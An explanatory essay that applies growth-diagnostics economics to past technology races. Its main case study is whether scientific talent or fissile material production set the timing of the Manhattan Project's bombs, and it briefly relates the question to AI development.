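# Scientific Talent or Physical Resources: What Limited Past Technology Races, and What Limits AI

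## What it means for talent or materials to limit a race

A technology race is a contest between rival teams, companies or states to be the first to develop a powerful technology. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced AI and spaceflight as examples. People often call any technology race an arms race, although that term also has a narrower, military meaning. In the most famous case, several governments tried to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. There were also races to develop penicillin, synthetic rubber and jet engines, to break codes, and to land on the Moon. Companies and states now compete over AI.

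All of these projects used both talent and physical resources. Talent means people who can find or apply knowledge that most trained workers in the field could not. Physical resources are materials, energy, factories, machines and the ordinary labour that builds and runs them. Which category a worker falls into depends on how many others could do the same work, not on job title. A machinist who can hold a tolerance that nobody else can reach counts as talent, while a chemist who runs routine assays in a factory counts as a physical resource because many other chemists could do the job.

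An input is the binding constraint on a project when only more of that input would speed the project up. A government that wants to speed up its own programme or slow a rival's needs to know which input that is. If talent is the constraint, it should recruit scientists or keep them from the rival. If physical resources are the constraint, it should build plants or cut off the rival's supplies.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, popularized the idea in the economics of poor countries. They argued that a government should look for the few obstacles that hold growth back most, because it lacks the political strength to carry out a long list of reforms. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply the method to workers' skills and stress that skills limit growth only when they are scarcer than the other inputs needed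 alongside them. To judge whether a shortage of physicists limited a country's nuclear program, we therefore also need to know how much uranium it had.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that economists have long modelled patent races and pre-emption (moving early to secure an advantage), and that competition speeds innovation under some conditions and weakens the incentive under others. Those models concern how much the contestants want to move fast, whereas the binding constraint determines whether their motivation and spending make any difference. A race also needs a finish line. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the race metaphor for AI partly because most readers take it to imply one. A bomb programme had an obvious finish line, but for AI an analyst has to pick a milestone, and different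 milestones may well have different binding constraints.

### Shadow prices and budgets

Economists measure scarcity with a shadow price: how much the goal would gain from one more unit of an input, whatever that unit costs to buy. In a race the goal is an early finish, so the shadow price comes out in time saved. If one more physicist would bring the finish forward by a week and one more crane would not move it, the physicist has a shadow price of a week and the crane has a shadow price of zero. That holds even if the crane costs fifty times as much. (Physicists and cranes have no common unit, so comparisons usually make more sense for equal percentage increases, or for equal sums spent.)

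In the model of Hausmann and colleagues, each obstacle to growth has a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct gain in welfare from shrinking that obstacle slightly. When the obstacle stops binding, its λ is zero. They advise reformers to rank obstacles by λ rather than by size. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if its firms do not want to invest. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the more extreme example of a huge tax on a poor country's aircraft industry.

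Budgets also mislead about which input limits a race. Spending on an input is its price times the quantity already bought, whereas the shadow price is the value of one more unit. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that scientific work accounted for only 8% of spending on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He argues that dollar figures understate the difficulty of the scientific parts, because scientists cost little to hire but no country could have gained many more elite ones before the war ended.

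This argument establishes that the supply of scientists was nearly fixed, but it does not establish that one more scientist would have brought the bomb sooner. A fixed supply of an input delays a project only if the rest of the work has to wait for it.

### How far one input can replace another

Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when one can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this, with zero meaning that no replacement is possible. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For talent T and physical resources R, with equal weights, output Y is

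Y = (½T^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If talent (T) and physical resources (R) both start at 1, output is also 1. The effect of raising R tenfold while T stays the same depends on σ. When σ is zero, output equals the smaller input, so it stays at 1. When σ is one, output is the square root of T × R, so it rises to √10, about 3.2. When σ is two, ρ is ½ and output rises to (½ + ½√10)², about 4.3. Even if the inputs were perfect substitutes, output would rise only to 5.5, because talent has half the weight and has not grown.

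The same tenfold rise in physical resources raises the relative shadow price of talent, which stayed fixed. One more unit of talent then adds ten times as much output as one more unit of physical resources if σ is one, and about 3.2 times as much if σ is two. The effect is larger when the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other.

When the elasticity is below one, output also has a ceiling if one input grows without limit and the other stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), output can at most double. The ceiling is four times the starting level at an elasticity of about 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), and 32 times at about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). Small differences in the elasticity therefore matter little at first but a great deal later. For AI, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks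 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports divergent estimates from two versions of its model.

Applying the formula to history requires caution for two reasons. First, Forethought notes that economists often estimate the elasticity where the ratio of the inputs varies only about twofold, while a crash programme can multiply one input a hundredfold. Second, the elasticity depends on how long people have to adjust. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that limited equipment at first constrains a sudden influx of workers, but that people later invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. If he is right, a race against a wartime deadline should show lower elasticities than a peacetime industry, because people have less time to redesign the process.

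### One finishing date, two branches of work

The production function describes a flow of output, but a project to build one device has a completion date. That date depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that takes longest.

Suppose a device needs 60 kg of a rare material and a finished design. A plant opens in month 12 and makes 5 kg a month, so the last kilogram arrives in month 24. The design needs 240 person-months of work, which 10 designers complete in 24 months.

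| Change | Material ready | Design ready | Device ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 24 | month 24 | month 24 |
| Twice the plant | month 18 | month 24 | month 24 |
| Twice the designers | month 24 | month 12 | month 24 |
| Both doubled | month 18 | month 12 | month 18 |
| One designer leaves | month 24 | month 26.7 | month 26.7 |

When talent and materials limit a project at the same time, doubling only the designers or only the plant gains nothing. An observer who saw only the number of designers grow would wrongly conclude that talent did not matter, and one who saw only the plant grow would make the same mistake about materials.

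The last row shows that losing one designer causes a delay of almost three months, even though adding ten saves no time. Historical evidence from sudden losses and sudden gains can therefore point in opposite directions without contradiction. A study showing that the loss of scientists did damage doesn't show what more scientists would have achieved.

Once both inputs have doubled, the plant alone determines the finish date, and the design is ready six months before it is needed, so fourteen designers would have done as well as twenty. Enlarging the plant further helps less and less, because no plant can deliver before month 12 and construction time becomes the limit. The example also assumes that twenty designers work twice as fast as ten, which is optimistic for a problem that one person has to think through.

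### Four tests for a binding constraint

Nobody can rerun the 1940s with a second plant to see whether it would have sped up the race. Economists who study growth can't rerun a country's history either, and *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out ways to diagnose a constraint from indirect signs. Santos and Hani adapt four of these to workers' skills, and all four also apply to races, though imperfectly.

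If an input is scarce, buyers should pay a high price for it. In Panama in 2010, foreign workers earned 47% more than Panamanians with similar schooling and experience, which suggests that certain skills were very scarce there. But subsidies and rationing can keep the prices of very scarce inputs low, and a high price doesn't always identify the input that limits growth. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, found that expensive electricity is not necessarily a sign that electricity is limiting a country's growth.

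Market prices are even less informative in a wartime race, where governments fix wages and allocate steel. A better guide is what officials gave up to get an input, such as the physicists they took from a radar laboratory or the projects whose priority ratings they overrode. This measures how valuable officials believed the input was, and they could be mistaken.

Relieving a true constraint should also produce a large response. Ghana had doubled the average schooling of its workforce by 2010 while income per head stagnated, so schooling was probably not what Ghana most lacked. Thailand's schooling rose more slowly, yet its economy took off, especially after 1990. But Japanese firms were investing heavily in Thailand in the same years, and Santos and Hani accept that the growth might not have happened without that investment.

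To tell which input limited a race, we can look for a date when one input jumped while the others held steady, and see whether the schedule then changed. For example, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, thought the uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany in 1945 brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Rodrik notes that "a constant cannot explain a change". If physicists were equally scarce throughout a project, their scarcity cannot by itself explain why the work sped up in its fourth year.

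People usually try to get around a constraint, so their attempts are also evidence of one. Firms short of skills train their own staff or hire abroad. Competitors in a technology race use substitute materials, try several methods in parallel, recruit refugees, or spy. But a workaround shows only that somebody felt a shortage, not that the shortage set the pace. In Ecuador, 74% of firms offered formal training in 2017, among the highest shares in the world, yet fewer than 5% called a badly educated workforce a major obstacle. In Chile fewer firms trained their workers (58%), but 22% named poor education as their biggest problem.

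The remaining test is to look at what thrives. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Ricardo Hausmann's observation that the Sahara has many camels and few hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. By the same logic, if skill is the constraint, activities that need little skill should do best. South Africa's exports fit this pattern, since industries that use less skill and more capital export more.

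In a race, the comparison is between rival designs or rival programmes. Ord reports that a heavy-water reactor needed 1 to 2 tonnes of uranium and a graphite reactor about 50. If uranium had been the only scarce thing, programmes that chose heavy water should have done better. However, heavy water was itself very hard to get. Comparisons of this kind work only when the design that needs less of one scarce resource does not need more of another.

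### Insight, grind and the prerequisites of a bomb

Ord distinguishes between steps of a project that need "insight" and steps that need "grind". In the first kind, highly talented individuals can produce sudden progress, such as a theoretical breakthrough. In the second, progress is steady and comes from large amounts of money or lower-skilled labour. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. They correspond roughly to talent and physical resources, although some talented work looks like grind from the outside. An expert might spend two years getting a delicate process to work without any sudden breakthrough, even though nobody else could have done the job.

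He draws the atomic bomb project as a diagram of nested boxes to show how the steps fit together. The project must complete every box in a vertical stack (joined by "and") but only one of the boxes placed side by side (joined by "or"). At the top level, the bomb required the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), major political commitment, and bomb development. Bomb development required either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb.

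Each of those divides into further boxes. The uranium-235 route needed the idea of using fast neutrons, a supply of natural uranium, a method of separating the isotope, and a gun-type bomb to fire one piece of uranium at another. The plutonium route needed the idea of the plutonium bomb, an efficient reactor layout, a graphite or heavy-water reactor, chemical separation of the plutonium, and an implosion bomb. Under each method of isotope separation, Ord places two boxes, "technique" and "work", which correspond to insight and grind.

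If the parts under an "and" in the diagram proceed side by side, the slowest one sets the finish date, as in the example of the plant and the designers, while under an "or" the fastest route sets it. In terms of the arithmetic above, an "and" behaves like an elasticity of zero, while an "or" lets a project that is short of one input switch to a route that needs less of it. Forethought draws a similar contrast between "weakest link" production, where one stalled input halts everything, and "strongest link" production, where one successful route is enough. Much of the disagreement over whether talent or materials limited a given race is about how many "or" branches were actually open.

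Ord also grades each box for difficulty. Almost every major power could do an "easy" step in under a year. Some major powers failed at a "medium" step or lost years on it. A "hard" step took a concerted effort by the best people in the world over about a year. The top grade, "extreme", covers both many years of worldwide scientific enquiry and the largest industrial project ever undertaken, so you can't tell from the grade whether a step needed scientific insight or industrial effort. Ord based the grades partly on how long each step took and how many programmes failed at it, so they summarise what happened well, but using them to explain it would be circular.

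Ord acknowledges that the diagram has gaps. It doesn't show the order of the steps, and all five powers began designing reactors before they had the idea of a plutonium bomb. It also doesn't show how work on one branch could partly help another, such as what scientists learned from reactors about uranium for the uranium bomb. Finally, it presents thermal diffusion as an alternative to other enrichment methods, but thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium to weapons grade and was useful only as a first stage for those methods.

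### Limits of the method

Five major powers attempted the bomb during the war, which Ord calls something of a natural experiment, meaning that the inputs varied without anyone planning a trial. But five is a very small number of cases, and the programmes differed in money, territory, leadership and luck all at once. Ord also warns that the process is partly random and might turn out differently even under identical conditions.

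Successful projects also leave better records. Historians can follow the American programme's spending month by month, but even there nobody took a careful census of the scientists, and the estimate Ord cites runs from 6,000 to 10,000. Spending and plant are documented in invoices, while evidence about talent often comes only from people's recollections. Histories based on accounts may therefore overstate the role of materials, and those based on memoirs may overstate the role of genius.

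Dani Rodrik has argued that asking successful firms what held them back may mislead an investigator, because those firms coped with the main obstacle. Hahn doubts this, remarking that a camel conserves water well but would surely still worry about it. He thinks there may be two sets of constraints, those that slow the survivors and those that stop others from ever appearing. In a race, those others include programmes that a government never approved, about which there is little to read.

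McCulloch and Zileviciute cite further objections to growth diagnostics: the signals are hard to identify, the supposed causes are not independent of each other, and the method is flexible enough that the result depends on how the analyst applies it. They also raise a problem of cause and effect. Tanzania grew by more than 7% a year with only 24% of its people connected to electricity, and growth raises demand for power, so a shortage can result from fast growth. Likewise, a crash programme may run short of copper or chemists because it is going well. Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint, but defends the method because it forces anyone who proposes a remedy to state which constraint they presume and their evidence for it.

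Constraints also change during a project. A programme may first lack an idea, then the money to act on it, then a plant, and then, as material accumulates, a design that works. Each shortage can limit progress in turn, so a participant who left halfway through will remember a different bottleneck from one who joined at the end.

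## Fissile material and the date of the first American bombs

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, directed the Manhattan Project, which made two kinds of atomic bomb. One used uranium-235 and destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the other used plutonium and destroyed Nagasaki three days later. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed both, while a far larger workforce built and ran the factories that made the fissile material. The uranium bomb is the clearer test of whether scientific talent or fissile material set the finishing date, because its design was fairly simple and historians can date both the design and the deliveries of uranium.

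### From natural uranium to bomb material

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The two are isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in mass but not in chemistry, so ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them. Engineers had to use the difference in mass, which is little more than 1%, and repeat the separation until most of the uranium was uranium-235. By the spring of 1945, the enriched uranium typically contained 80–89% uranium-235, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon and its scientists.

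Three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did this work. One of them, codenamed Y-12, used machines called calutrons, which fired electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms followed a tighter curve, so collectors in slightly different places caught the two isotopes. Because one pass was not enough, large "Alpha" calutrons first raised the uranium-235 content to about 15%, according to Berkeley Lab's history of the machines its scientists invented, and smaller "Beta" calutrons then enriched that product further. The site ended up with 1,152 calutrons, 864 of them Alphas, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Y-12 Plant*.

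K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Pumps drove a corrosive uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often than the heavier ones. Each barrier changed the mixture so little that the gas had to pass through thousands of stages.

The third plant, S-50, used thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope gathers near the hotter of two surfaces and rises. It was simple to build but needed enormous amounts of steam. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), Groves estimated that enriching uranium by this method alone would have cost at least two billion dollars, more than the entire project cost.

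Plutonium came from Hanford, in Washington State, where production started in a nuclear reactor. Splitting uranium-235 atoms released neutrons, graphite blocks slowed them, and some of the uranium-238 absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists could dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium with ordinary reactions, though on an industrial scale and in intense radiation. Ord notes that workers ran the extraction plant by remote control, watching it on early closed-circuit television. According to him, the programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 2,000 tonnes of very pure graphite.

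### What the project cost

The most detailed cost figures come from Hewlett and Anderson, the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces their figures, which run to the end of 1945. "Plant" in the last column appears to mean construction and other one-off costs, though Wellerstein says Hewlett and Anderson never defined it.

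| Item | Cost, $ million | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, electromagnetic | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% | 62% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
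| Heavy water plants and overhead | 64 | 3% | 60% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Ord gives a total of $1.83 billion to the end of August 1945, with 60% for Oak Ridge and 20% for Hanford. His shares are slightly lower than those in the table because he adds $76 million for the air force's bombers and training. That amount is probably too high, because the same $76 million appears in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* on a page that gives its figures in 1996 dollars. In wartime dollars it would be about $7 million, which would reduce Ord's total to roughly $1.76 billion.

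Ord also says that two thirds of the money went on construction, whereas the share for plant was nearly three quarters by Hewlett and Anderson's figures. He estimates that construction also took two thirds of the roughly 220,000 person-years of labour. The contractors' workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, excluding several thousand military personnel. Conditions were bad and people left quickly, so about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

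These numbers were large for one weapon but small for the United States at war. The whole project cost as much as nine days of the country's war spending. Wellerstein reports that the physicist Cameron Reed went through the electricity records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the power produced in the country. The Department of Energy's history of the project (2010) puts the share at a seventh by the end of the war, which is almost certainly wrong.

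About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on producing fissile material. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and he quotes Oppenheimer's 1945 testimony to Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Oppenheimer had just said that there would have been no bomb without scientists either. His point was that the project needed both scientists and industry, which could be true however the budget was divided and doesn't show which was delaying the other.

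### Where the plants fell behind

In May 1942 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the calutron, told the government's uranium committee that a plant making 100 grams of uranium-235 a day could deliver its first product within a year. The committee recommended spending $12 million on it, but Y-12, the calutron plant that was eventually built, cost about forty times as much.

Groves told the contractors in January 1943 that he wanted the first group of 96 calutrons running by 1 July. According to the Department of Energy, construction soon got ahead of the blueprints, and there were never enough workers skilled enough to meet the specifications. In July Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as earlier estimated, and Groves agreed to double the size of the plant.

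Nobody had tested the process in a pilot plant. When operators started the first calutrons in the autumn of 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the first group down on 15 December. By the end of February 1944, the second group had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%. The first four groups did not run together until April, four months late. The Beta calutrons then needed a complete redesign because their beams did not separate the isotopes sharply enough.

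K-25 had a more basic problem. The theory of gaseous diffusion was straightforward, but nobody could make a good enough barrier. Builders began work on the half-mile-long main building before a usable barrier existed. In late summer 1943 the project's leaders cut the plant's target to about 50% enrichment, and in early 1944 Groves ordered a crash programme on the barrier. The remaining option was to manufacture so much barrier material that there would be enough even if most of it failed inspection. This would have used money to partly make up for a missing insight. By the summer of 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

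The first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944 and began losing power within a day because fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had built in more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading the extra channels with uranium overcame the loss. Even so, in February 1945 Los Alamos still did not expect to receive plutonium in quantity until May.

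Fissile material was sometimes scarce because of a lack of know-how rather than a lack of physical resources in the sense used here. The plants received enormous amounts of concrete and labour, but they stood idle or ran badly because people were still learning to make and operate the equipment.

### How money bought time

In 1942 the project's leaders did not know which method of producing fissile material would work. The calutron worked on a laboratory scale, but no reactor had worked yet, and no one could promise that a full-sized diffusion plant would. So they paid for the electromagnetic plant, the gaseous diffusion plant and the reactors at the same time. They also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors, though the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

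Y-12 was, in hindsight, the most expensive part of this insurance. Gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper by mid-1945, and workers had dismantled every Alpha calutron at Y-12 by the end of 1946. But if the government had backed only gaseous diffusion, it would have had no uranium bomb in the summer of 1945, because the diffusion plant, K-25, was only just reaching 23% enrichment the day before the bombing of Hiroshima.

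The plants were also more useful in series than as rivals. Ord writes that the Americans realised very late in the war that each method was most efficient at a different level of enrichment. The Department of Energy's chronology shows that they came to this realisation in steps. In late summer 1943, the leaders decided that K-25 would supply partly enriched uranium to Y-12. In April 1944, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about a small thermal diffusion plant that Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the navy, was building in Philadelphia. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build one with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's 100, and supplied it with steam from K-25's nearly finished power station.

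A calutron handles a roughly fixed number of atoms an hour, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed roughly doubles the amount it collects. Between January and June 1945, Y-12 made about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which examines the calutron because Iraq later built its own. That is 200 grams a day, twice the original target. Some of the gain came from doubling the plant, so it is hard to say how much the new feed contributed. S-50 accounted for less than 1% of the project's spending.

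Scientists had known about thermal diffusion all along. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, had received reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942 and judged that the method would take too long to make a major contribution. If they had thought of it as a first stage rather than a complete method, the plant could probably have started much earlier without more physicists.

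Y-12's magnet coils required huge quantities of copper, which the war had made scarce. In the best-known improvisation, the army borrowed silver, another good conductor, from the US Treasury to use instead. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* traces more than 14,000 tons of silver bars that contractors melted down between October 1942 and September 1944 and made into coils and busbars (the heavy conductors that carry current to the magnets). Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* values the loan at $600 million, more than the plant itself had cost by the end of 1945. The Treasury got nearly all of the silver back after the war, although 67 tons stayed in use until 1970.

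The loan illustrates the difference between a price and a shadow price. Silver was far more expensive than copper, but the Treasury's silver was sitting in vaults, so lending it took almost nothing away from the war effort. Each ton of copper would have come out of some other part of war production. The swap did not put Y-12 on schedule. According to the Department of Energy, persistent shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators then became the most serious threat to Groves's deadline. The silver coils were also among those that failed that winter.

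### When the gun was ready and when the uranium came

The uranium bomb used the gun design, and the scientists' job was to have it ready before the fissile material arrived. *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985), the army's official history of the project, gives most of the dates needed to check whether they did.

| Date | The gun | The uranium |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1944 | Los Alamos settles the specifications and orders three guns | Y-12 has made about 200 grams, at 12% |
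| August 1944 | Design work continues | Groves forecasts that a gun bomb will be ready by 1 August 1945 |
| December 1944 | Design work continues | Groves and Conant reserve all uranium-235 for the gun |
| February 1945 | Los Alamos freezes the design and expects a usable model by July | Y-12 is making about 6 kg a month |
| 26–29 July 1945 | Most of the parts reach the Pacific island of Tinian by ship | The last of the uranium arrives by air |
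| 1–6 August 1945 | The bomb is ready, and bad weather delays the attack until 6 August | |

Los Alamos had a final design about five months before the last of the uranium reached Tinian. The finished gun was ready only shortly before the uranium, since the laboratory did not expect a usable model until July. But the gun team had no reason to finish months before there was uranium to put in the gun, so the July date may not show how fast the team could have worked. The dates alone may therefore be weak evidence that design and material limited the bomb equally.

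Groves's forecast of August 1944 is better evidence. He told General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that if the project had to rely on the gun design alone, the first bomb would be ready around 1 August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of the year. A factory that has made one gun can soon make another, so a gap of two and a half to five months between bombs makes sense only if the uranium was accumulating slowly. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) quotes a memo in which Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos, predicted that for some time bombs would become available so rarely that their military effect would "probably be relatively small".

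That forecast, made a year in advance, was also accurate almost to the day. The forecast date for the plutonium bomb kept slipping, from late 1944 to the spring of 1945 and then to a first test on 16 July. Its designers found in 1944 that a gun would be too slow for plutonium, so they had to make implosion work, using explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards. Groves may have been lucky with the uranium date, but a schedule that depends on how fast plants produce material should be easier to predict than one that depends on an unsolved problem.

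*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* describes a plan to use the gun bomb without a full-scale test, which Groves thought unnecessary. A test would have used up the first bomb's uranium, and an attack with a second gun bomb would have come months later. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested after the plutonium test in July 1945 that the same uranium be reworked into several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because he wanted to use the bomb as soon as possible.

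### Were scientists the scarcer input?

Ord raises a serious objection to treating the project as mainly industrial. He argues that money could not have bought many more elite scientists before the war ended. Radar and other war work needed them too, and he calls them "a tightly constrained resource", separate from money and less skilled labour.

The price test from growth diagnostics does not settle the matter. The 8% of spending that went on science covers Los Alamos and other research and development, and Hewlett and Anderson's figures class most of that as plant, so scientists' pay must have been a smaller share still. Wartime pay is a poor measure of how scarce scientists were, but officials gave up a lot for both scientists and materials, which suggests that both were scarce. The project held the top AA-1 priority rating for supplies from September 1942, and it borrowed a national silver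 reserve. In July 1944 Groves had Westinghouse and General Electric drop their work on one improved calutron to free their engineers for Lawrence's gamble on a completely new type.

We learn more by asking what easing each shortage would have done, at least for the uranium bomb. Jones records that the gun researchers were constantly short of experienced staff but that their work advanced smoothly anyway. More physicists would have eased a real shortage without bringing the attack forward. Those already at Los Alamos often had no material for experiments. According to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), substantial amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium began to arrive only in late 1944 and 1945. Before that, the metallurgists had to develop methods for plutonium using microscopic quantities. More enriched uranium would have brought the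 attack forward, at least until the gun itself became the limit.

Ord's argument is stronger for the plants. If someone had found a good barrier in 1943, K-25 could have started enriching uranium much sooner, and the calutrons might have started on time if more people had understood their faults. So talent may have limited the supply of uranium, even though the bomb's designers were waiting for that uranium. Nobody can show that extra scientists would have solved the barrier problem faster, since a government can add researchers and still not get the idea it needs. But they might have, so the wait for uranium cannot be attributed to concrete, copper and labour alone.

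Talent could also replace material directly. In the summer of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited Los Alamos and calculated that a fast enough implosion would set off a bomb with less fissile material, and less pure material, than anyone had thought possible. Jones says this offered a way to save "precious months". In February 1944 Groves's committee told the president that such a bomb had a fair chance of being ready by late that year. The plants could not have supplied enough material for a gun bomb by then, however much money was spent. But the saving depended on making implosion work, which took until July 1945.

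## Ideas and measurements that money could not replace

Von Neumann's calculation was one of several cases where work on nuclear weapons had to wait for someone's idea or a single measurement. Three of these waits are dated well enough to ask whether more staff or money would have shortened them: finding out roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, making implosion work for plutonium, and thinking of a workable hydrogen bomb design. The gas centrifuge is a fourth case, in which the Americans gave up before anyone had solved the problem.

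### How much uranium a bomb needs

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, so physicists first thought of slowing the neutrons down, as a reactor does. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. A bomb therefore has to use fast neutrons, in fairly pure uranium-235. Ord reports that the American programme overlooked this for two years, until the British pointed out the problem and the solution.

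Whether a bomb was practical then depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published estimates of 13 to 44 tons. If a bomb had needed even one tonne of uranium-235, the calutrons would have taken almost fourteen years to produce it at their 1945 rate of about 200 grams a day.

Two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, changed the estimate. Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Peierls published a formula for the critical mass with fast neutrons in the autumn of 1939, but put no numbers into it because physicists knew the necessary values only roughly. Around February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. They guessed the values and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

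The modern figure is about 46 kg, so their estimate was too low by a factor of more than seventy. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to a guess about how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Nobody had isolated even a gram of the isotope, and Pearson argues that the guess was reasonable at the time.

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, warned that such a bomb could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably devastate the centre of a big city. Their warning led the British government to set up a group of scientists codenamed the MAUD Committee. In its report of July 1941, the MAUD Committee (1941) recalled starting "with more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a bomb could be made with about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could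 make 1 kg a day, enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee foresaw no delay from the design, because it expected the firing mechanism to take only a month or two to work out, and this could be done while the plant was producing uranium.

These estimates were far too optimistic. The American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much, and the first uranium bomb came about nineteen months after the committee's date. It also contained five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had thought necessary. But the report had lowered the estimated amount of uranium needed from tons to kilograms, which made a factory worth considering. The true critical mass of 46 kg might also have been encouraging enough, since a plant making 1 kg a day would produce that much in under seven weeks. It is much less clear whether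 any government would have started in 1941 if it had known the true cost.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant in Washington in July 1941, days after an American scientific review had disappointed Bush. The Department of Energy records that they brought in Enrico Fermi to lead the theoretical work. Bush also ordered a new review, partly to check the British figures for the critical mass.

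The wait lasted about fourteen months in Britain, counting from the news of fission in January 1939, and about two and a half years in the United States. A small budget does not explain the American delay well, because the calculation cost almost nothing and Peierls's formula was already in print. The MAUD Committee noticed that most American effort was going into atomic power, so extra money might just have paid for more of that work. A larger staff would have improved the odds that somebody asked Frisch's question, but nobody could have planned when that would happen.

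### Implosion

The MAUD Committee was roughly right that the firing mechanism would not delay a uranium bomb, but plutonium was different. When a reactor makes plutonium-239, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons on its own. In a gun design, these neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would fizzle. Removing the plutonium-240 was practically impossible because it is another isotope of the same element.

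Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who helped discover plutonium, had warned that this might happen. But nobody could confirm it until an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge had made some plutonium to measure, so more physicists could not have settled the question before then. The measurements confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. By then the first of the big reactors at Hanford was almost complete and the second was half built, according to the Atomic Archive.

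Hanford eventually accounted for about a fifth of the project's spending, and its plutonium was now useless for the war unless somebody made implosion work. Progress on implosion therefore became much more valuable that month. Ord suggests that the Americans may even have benefited from not foreseeing the problem earlier, because they might then have abandoned plutonium altogether.

Implosion was at first a low priority at Los Alamos because the gun looked much simpler. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran the early tests and struggled to make the material collapse evenly. Von Neumann's calculations in 1943 persuaded Oppenheimer to take the method more seriously, and Oppenheimer put George Kistiakowsky, an explosives chemist, in charge of perfecting it. After the gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. According to the Department of Energy, Robert Bacher led a division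 to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, Kistiakowsky led one for explosives, and Hans Bethe continued to run the theoretical work.

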